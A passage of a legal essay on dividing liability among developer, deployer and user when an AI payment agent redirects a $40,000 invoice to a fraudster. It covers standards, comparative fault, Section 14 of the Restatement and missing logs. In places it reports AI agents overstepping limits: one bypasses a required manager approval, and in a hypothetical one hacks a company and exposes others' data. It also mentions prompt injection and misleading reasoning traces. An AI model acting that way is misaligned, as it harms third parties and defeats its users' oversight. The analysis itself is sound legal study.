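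*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) sums up the resulting law by calling custom "a floor of knowledge, not … a ceiling of obligation". If some bookkeeping products hold changed account numbers until someone confirms them, this is good evidence that the precaution is practical. If none do, the deployer can use that in its defence, but a court may still find the whole industry careless.

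The parties would also argue about whose custom applies. Software companies have only a few years' experience with payment agents, while accounts departments have dealt with false invoices for much longer. The trial judge in *Schultz* expected a telephone call without relying on an AI standard.

### Current guidance on agents

Official guidance gives a claimant further evidence, mostly in general terms. In a January 2026 request for information, NIST (2026) observed that organisations were already applying least privilege to agents, giving each program only the access its task requires. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced guidance on adopting agents, written jointly with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) listed privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than it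 should have, among the risks. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance concentrates on multi-agent systems, so it may fit a single bookkeeping agent less closely.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications built on language models. Its list also includes "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model broad permissions, sensitive functions and freedom to act alone. Excessive agency describes the redirected invoice better than prompt injection does, because the hijacked mailbox contains no planted instruction.

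More detailed American controls are still on the way. NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and to groups of agents. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed, and the only outline it offered was for predictive AI. (The title follows a September executive order telling US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

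A deployer sued over a loss in late 2026 therefore couldn't easily claim it didn't know about the advice to limit what agents can do. But it could fairly say that no official American standard for agents specified exactly how to handle a change of bank details.

### Why early standards won't be safe harbours

Following a recognised standard may not protect AI companies from liability, though many hope it will. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions about technology, from ladders to medical devices, and found that courts almost never treat compliance as conclusive. Breaking a standard is rarely enough on its own to prove liability either. The survey is fairly small, but its finding on compliance matches the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper*.

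They expect courts to give early AI standards even less deference. A mature standard is persuasive because it reflects what a trade has learned from its accidents, but people are writing AI standards before most AI accidents have happened. A committee writing rules for payment agents today would have few lawsuits and little incident data to draw on.

Such standards would still matter as evidence. An expert witness could use one to explain what a competent process looks like or to show that a precaution was feasible. The other side could answer that the standard was written for developers, not deployers, or that it appeared after the loss. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts sometimes accept a later standard as proof that a precaution was possible earlier, but not as proof that everyone should already have adopted it. If NIST published a control for changed account numbers in 2027, the wholesaler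 might use it in a case about a 2026 fraud, but only to show that the precaution was possible in 2026.

A company's own documents can also be evidence of the standard of care. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects courts to infer what counts as reasonable care from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and internal policies, and warns that claimants may present a company's ambitious promises as a duty it failed to meet. If a deployer's policy requires "independent verification of all payment changes" but its product relies on email, the wholesaler could cite that policy against it. Och advises companies to adopt realistic policies and follow them rather than have none.

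Legislatures can give standards more force than courts do. According to Hurwitz and Lu, some statutes create a rebuttable presumption in favour of a company that complied with a standard, and a few make compliance practically conclusive for narrow categories of claim. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence to tort claims over a data breach if its written cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

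A clinic in Ohio might rely on that defence if an outsider tricked its agent into releasing patients' records. The clinic could escape liability even if its security programme did little about planted instructions, because the general frameworks mostly predate agents. The defence wouldn't help the bookkeeping deployer, because a payment to the wrong account is not a breach of personal data. If its agent could redirect $40,000 because of an email alone, a security certificate would be one piece of evidence in the deployer's favour, but the lack of a telephone call to confirm the change would be strong evidence against it.

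## Dividing the loss among developer, deployer and user

A deployer may be careless if it lets an email alone redirect $40,000, but other parties may have been careless too. The wholesaler may have switched off a safeguard, and the developer may have failed to disclose a weakness it found in testing. A court then has to decide how much of the loss each should bear, and who should cover the share of a fraudster nobody can find.

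### What each party controls and knows

Between March and May 2026, a working group convened by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, discussed who should be legally responsible for AI agents. Its members were lawyers, academics, officials and company staff, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. None came from a consumer organisation. The resulting report, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), starts its analysis of negligence from what each party controls, because a party can take only the precautions within its control.

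The report divides the supply chain into seven groups. For the redirected invoice, three are enough. (In IMDA's vocabulary, the bookkeeping software company is a "system provider", and a "deployer" is a business that uses an agent.)

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it can't easily see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training, built-in safeguards and updates | Its own test results and reports of successful attacks | Which products use the model to pay bills, and with what permissions |
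| Deployer | Tools, permissions, checks, default settings and most logs | That its product acts on emailed bank details | The model's training, and each customer's dealings with suppliers |
| User | The task, the access it grants and any optional safeguards | Who its suppliers are and how to reach them | How the model and the product work inside |

The party that knows about a weakness often can't fix it. The developer may know that its model follows instructions hidden in invoices, but it can't add a hold on new account numbers to someone else's product. The deployer can add one but may not realise how much it is needed. If the developer shares its test results, more of the responsibility moves to the deployer. A warning that an agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions", as the terms of use put it in IMDA's hypothetical case, should shift much less responsibility, because the deployer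 can't act on it. The working group worried that every company in the chain would pass such disclaimers down until the end user bore all the risk.

Members disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some would have developers guard only against general risks, since they can't anticipate every product that others will build. Others thought developers should do more because they have the most control over the model. Even on the narrower view, developers would have to guard against planted instructions, because the report lists vulnerability to adversarial prompts among the general risks. The disagreement matters more for the hijacked mailbox, where the model reads a message that looks legitimate and the danger comes from what the product lets it do next.

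### The cheapest way to avoid the loss

One common principle places a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply it to AI agents. They note that users may be unable to spot a defect in an agent, or to change how it works if they do, which favours making the provider pay. But providers can't predict how customers will use their agents and don't want to accept risks they can't quantify, so Gabison and Xian think the parties should divide much of the liability by contract once lawmakers or courts have made clear who is liable by default.

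In the redirected invoice example, both of their points support placing loss on the deployer. The deployer knows that the product pays bills, unlike the developer, and can change how it pays them, unlike the wholesaler.

The principle works less well when two parties must both take care. In the earlier example, telephone calls costing 6,000 dollars a year prevented 18,000 dollars of fraud. Suppose the wholesaler's staff have to make the calls, and can do so only if the deployer holds each changed account number on a screen, which would cost the deployer 1,000 dollars a year for this customer. Neither step prevents fraud without the other, because staff can't check a change they never see, and a hold is useless if they release it without calling.

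If the law put every loss on the deployer, the wholesaler would save 6,000 dollars by not calling. If the wholesaler bore every loss, the deployer would skip the 1,000-dollar screen unless it feared losing customers. The frauds would continue under either rule, although spending 7,000 dollars on both precautions would prevent most of them.

Negligence handles this better. The deployer has to build the screen to avoid liability. The wholesaler then bears the remaining losses, so it has good reason to spend 6,000 dollars on calls that prevent 18,000 in losses. A deployer could also make the calls itself. It then wouldn't depend on the customer's care, and the simple principle would work again.

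### When approval should count against the user

If the wholesaler approved the payment, or chose to let the agent pay without asking, the deployer will argue that the wholesaler was careless too. Gabison and Xian point out that people who act through human agents can be legally liable for choosing them carelessly or failing to supervise them. A wholesaler that gave its bank login to a general-purpose assistant and never looked at the payments might have been careless in both ways.

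The Singapore group suggested holding the owner of an agent sold to the general public to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Members doubted that such a person should have to watch the agent constantly, because the burden would be heavy, especially as agents take on more tasks. They also noted that the law can set a higher standard for some people than for others, as it does for executive directors compared with non-executive ones. A wholesaler with an accounts department should know about invoice fraud, though it may never have heard of prompt injection.

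Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, would go further and protect end users from negligence claims, leaving them liable only for reckless or intentional misuse. Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who posts a scandalous story without knowing that an AI made it up. Protection makes sense for that blogger, but less sense for a business that read a clear warning about changed bank details and turned the safeguard off to save time. Pearson is also concerned with users who are sued by others, whereas the wholesaler is suing to recover its own money. A court could refuse to compensate it for losses caused by its own carelessness without making it liable to anyone.

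General knowledge that AI makes mistakes shouldn't count for much against the user. Schneier describes a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected Google's arguments that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. That case was about false statements, and a court might expect more checking from a business about to send 40,000 dollars. But a deployer that relied only on a general warning would be making much the same argument as Google.

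A better test is whether the person could have prevented the loss using the information the product showed them. An approval proves very little if the screen hid the new account number, and a person's two-hundredth approval of the day should carry less weight than one given to a lone request. The Singapore group discussed keeping human authorisation for the more significant decisions and letting routine ones proceed without it.

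Choosing an autonomous mode should count against the user only if the choice contributed to the loss. If the wholesaler had turned off an alert for payments above 50,000 dollars, that can't have contributed to the loss of a 40,000 dollar payment. An agent may also ignore the limits its user sets. One member of the Singapore group described an agent that needed a manager's approval to release a software fix, could not reach the manager, and bypassed the requirement. A user who had left that safeguard on would not be at fault for the agent bypassing it.

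A car accident shows how a jury may divide responsibility between a careless user and the company whose product made carelessness easy. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. The car went through an intersection at more than 60 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to check that they were paying attention. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

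A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), but Tesla's appeal is pending. In a July 2026 brief, business groups objected that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

Benavides was a bystander. According to Marquette Law School, if the driver had been the one injured, the same percentages would have left him with nothing in most states, because a claimant who bears most of the fault usually can't recover. The wholesaler is like the driver, since it both used the product and suffered the loss. A stranger whose bank details an agent leaks is like the bystander, and the user's carelessness doesn't reduce that person's claim.

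### Comparative fault and the missing fraudster

Under comparative fault, a jury gives each responsible party a percentage, and the claimant's damages fall by the claimant's own share. What the others pay depends on whether their liability is joint and several or only several. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. *History of O.C.G.A. § 51-12-33*, an account of Georgia's law, notes that a defendant with a very minor role could pay the entire judgment. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the claimant absorbs the share of anyone who cannot be found or has no money.

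A defendant that has paid more than its share can often claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution. An expert quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* compares this to a shop that is sued by a homeowner over a faulty product and then pursues the manufacturer. A contribution claim against an untraceable fraudster is worthless, so the important question is who has to pay the fraudster's share.

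Under one possible rule, in Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The idea is that a company whose job was to guard against a fraud shouldn't pay less because the fraud happened.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the fraudster used the imitated thread. The deployer's product changed bank details in response to an email. The wholesaler had turned off the product's on-screen alert about changed details. The developer had learned from its tests that the model often missed lookalike addresses, and had told nobody. A jury gives 60% of the responsibility to the fraudster, 20% to the deployer, 15% to the wholesaler and 5% to the developer. Assume too that the law allows a negligence claim for purely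 financial loss, which it often doesn't, and that no contract caps the damages.

| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Wholesaler recovers | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, fraudster counted | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Section 14 applied to the deployer | $32,000 | $2,000 | $34,000 | $6,000 |
| Fraudster left out of the comparison | $20,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |

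When the court leaves the fraudster out, it divides the whole loss among the three careless parties in the ratio 20 to 15 to 5, so the deployer bears 50%, the wholesaler 37.5% and the developer 12.5%.

Full joint and several liability would also entitle the wholesaler to 34,000 dollars, but would let it collect the full amount from the developer, whose fault was only 5%. If the deployer were a small company that had gone bankrupt, applying Section 14 to the deployer alone would leave the wholesaler with only the developer's 2,000 dollars.

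The rules also give different results when the crime is cleverer or more shocking. Suppose the fraudster's cunning leads the jury to assign him 90% and divide the remaining 10% among the others in the same proportions as before. Under several liability, the wholesaler's recovery falls from 10,000 dollars to 2,500. Under section 14, it rises to 38,500. If the court leaves the fraudster out of the apportionment, it stays at 25,000. Several liability can therefore reduce what a careless deployer owes because the attacker was skilled, even after the court has decided that the attacker's skill doesn't excuse the deployer.

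This is a strong argument against several liability in these cases, but section 14 also has a weakness. In the original example, the deployer pays 80% of the loss under section 14 and the wholesaler bears 15%, although they were almost equally careless. That seems right if the wholesaler made an ordinary mistake. If the wholesaler knowingly refused a good safeguard, it is fairer to leave the fraudster out of the division, because the wholesaler then bears $15,000 of the loss instead of $6,000.

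### How states treat the fraudster's share

A Georgia case closely resembles this example. Maury Hatcher had a lawyer at Alston & Bird set up a company to hold his family's property, and then embezzled from it. The company won more than $4 million from Hatcher but couldn't collect it, so it sued the law firm. The jury put 60% of the fault on Hatcher, 32% on the firm and 8% on the company. The trial judge ordered the firm to pay 32% of the damages, and the appeal court raised this to 92%, according to BCLP's *The Supreme Court of Georgia Sheds New Light on Apportionment of Damages* (2021). Law360's *Biggest Georgia Decisions of 2020* reports that the judgment rose from $683,522 to $1.7 million.

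The appeal court relied on the wording of Georgia's statute, not on a view about who should guard against theft. The statute divided damages only where a claimant had sued "more than one person", and the company had sued only the firm. The state's supreme court agreed in 2021, though it accepted that the legislature may have wanted something else. The next year, the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 961* changed the words to "one or more persons". A wholesaler suing only the deployer in Georgia today would probably recover just the deployer's share of the damages.

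In Indiana, the estate of a motel guest sued the motel's owner for failing to protect the guest from a criminal. An intermediate court adopted section 14, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2012), but the state's supreme court refused to, in an opinion excerpted in Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). The supreme court reasoned that Indiana's statute defines fault to include intentional acts, has replaced joint liability, and gives defendants no right of contribution. Under section 14, the owner would therefore have had to pay the criminal's share of the damages without being able to recover it from him.

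The Indiana court added that a jury may give a careless owner a larger share than the criminal if the crime couldn't have happened without the owner's carelessness. A jury that took this view of the deployer might give it 50% and the fraudster 30%, leaving the other shares unchanged. The wholesaler would then recover 22,000 dollars even under several liability. But that amount depends on how a particular jury compares carelessness with theft, which have no common scale.

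The same opinion shows that states differ on whether careless defendants can reduce their share of the loss by pointing to a crime they should have guarded against. Decisions in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have not allowed this, while courts in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota compare the defendant's fault with the criminal's and make each party pay only its own share.

Texas has a procedure that suits cases where the hacker is unknown. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant can ask the court to name an unidentified criminal as "John Doe" or "Jane Doe", so that the jury can assign that person a percentage of responsibility. The person named owes nothing as a result, but the percentage can reduce what the defendant pays. In *Mesina v. Walgreen's* (2015), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, a store sought to name an unknown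 assailant this way.

California law is more favorable to someone who has lost money. The California Supreme Court has explained that careless defendants remained jointly and severally liable after the state adopted comparative fault. In 1986 voters abolished joint liability for non-economic harm, such as pain and distress, in injury and property cases. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.2* shows that the change does not cover verifiable monetary losses. If a California court allowed the wholesaler's claim at all, it might therefore let the wholesaler collect 34,000 dollars from either company.

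Leaving the fraudster out can also hurt a claimant. Under Georgia's statute, reproduced in Justia's *2022 Georgia Code* (2022), a claimant who is at least 50% responsible recovers nothing. If the wholesaler's share were 20%, the deployer's 15% and the developer's 5%, the wholesaler would recover 8,000 dollars under several liability with the fraudster counted. In a state that left the fraudster out but had the same cut-off, the wholesaler's share would rise to 50% and the wholesaler would recover nothing.

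### Who should suffer for missing logs

All these percentages depend on facts that somebody has to prove. The wholesaler may insist that the alert was on, while the deployer insists it was off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes the kind of record that would settle this dispute. It is an auditable chain from the source data through the system's decision and action to the effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. For the redirected invoice, the record would include the fraudulent email, the old and new account numbers, the alert's setting at that moment, and the tool calls that changed the account record and released the payment.

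A court should put more trust in records of what the agent read and did than in the agent's own written reasoning. The Singapore group warned that such reasoning may not accurately represent how a model reached its decision.

If a gap in the evidence counts against the claimant, the company that keeps the logs can profit from losing them. Suppose a full log would show that the agent had flagged the new account number as suspicious and that the product hid the flag. The jury would then assign 40% of the fault to the deployer and 40% to the fraudster. Under several liability, the full log would raise the deployer's payment from $8,000 to $16,000, so losing the log saves the deployer $8,000.

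A court can stop a party from benefiting from its own missing records by presuming that they would have supported the other side. The Singapore group suggested record-keeping duties and presumptions to help claimants, though it wanted further study of both. European data protection law already requires an organisation that holds personal data to prove that its security was adequate.

The presumption should cover only what the missing record would have shown. If the deployer lost the history of the alert's settings, a court could presume that the alert was on, which would remove the basis for the wholesaler's 15% share. The missing history wouldn't be evidence about the developer's tests. A wholesaler that deleted the fraudulent email after discovering the loss should itself bear the consequences, because nobody could then tell whether the message was a crude fake or came from the supplier's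 real mailbox.

Deliberately destroying evidence is worse than never having kept it, and juries may punish those who do it. Marquette Law School's discussion of the $200 million in punitive damages the jury awarded in the Tesla trial mentions suggestions at trial that the company had deleted data from the crash.

### The loss that remains when everyone took care

None of these rules helps if only the fraudster did anything wrong, as in the earlier example where he had also taken over the supplier's telephone line. Even section 14 can't shift his share to anyone else, because it applies only to a party that is already liable for failing to guard against the fraud.

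The Singapore group found the same gap in a case without deception. In its hypothetical, Alice tells her agent to book a popular class at midnight and to ask her before doing anything important. When the agent can't open the file containing her card details, it hacks the company that stores the file and exposes other people's data. The group accepted that the harm could have occurred even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

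Members disagreed about what should follow. Some argued that agents are known to behave unpredictably, so those who build and use them have accepted the risk. Others feared that open-ended liability would keep companies out of the market, or would treat careful and careless firms alike. Possible compromises included limiting strict liability to particular high-risk uses or to consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only victims within one or two steps of the agent. The group also considered making one company pay the victim first and then recover from the others. That could help with small losses, because a wholesaler would not hire technical experts to recover 2,000 dollars from the developer.

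For losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented, the report suggests considering how clearly companies disclosed the risks, how reasonable it was to rely on the agent, and who benefits from it. If the deployer advertised that its product "verifies every supplier", it has a weak case for leaving the loss with the wholesaler. However, the wholesaler gets most of the benefit, which supports leaving the loss with it. In the earlier invented figures, the agent saves the wholesaler 60,000 dollars a year in clerks' time, and the deployer earns 1,200 dollars in fees.

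Those figures also suggest that the wholesaler will end up paying for this risk under any rule. A deployer that had to cover the 2,000 dollars a year of fraud that gets past the telephone calls would raise its price to at least 3,200 dollars. The wholesaler would probably be better off paying that than facing a sudden loss of 40,000 dollars every twenty years or so, and it would still keep most of its savings. It might also buy insurance, but *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that conventional policies were never built for AI agents.

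A stranger whose records leak can't make that bargain. If lawmakers want companies to pay for some losses that reasonable care couldn't have prevented, they have a much stronger case for compensating the stranger than for compensating the wholesaler.
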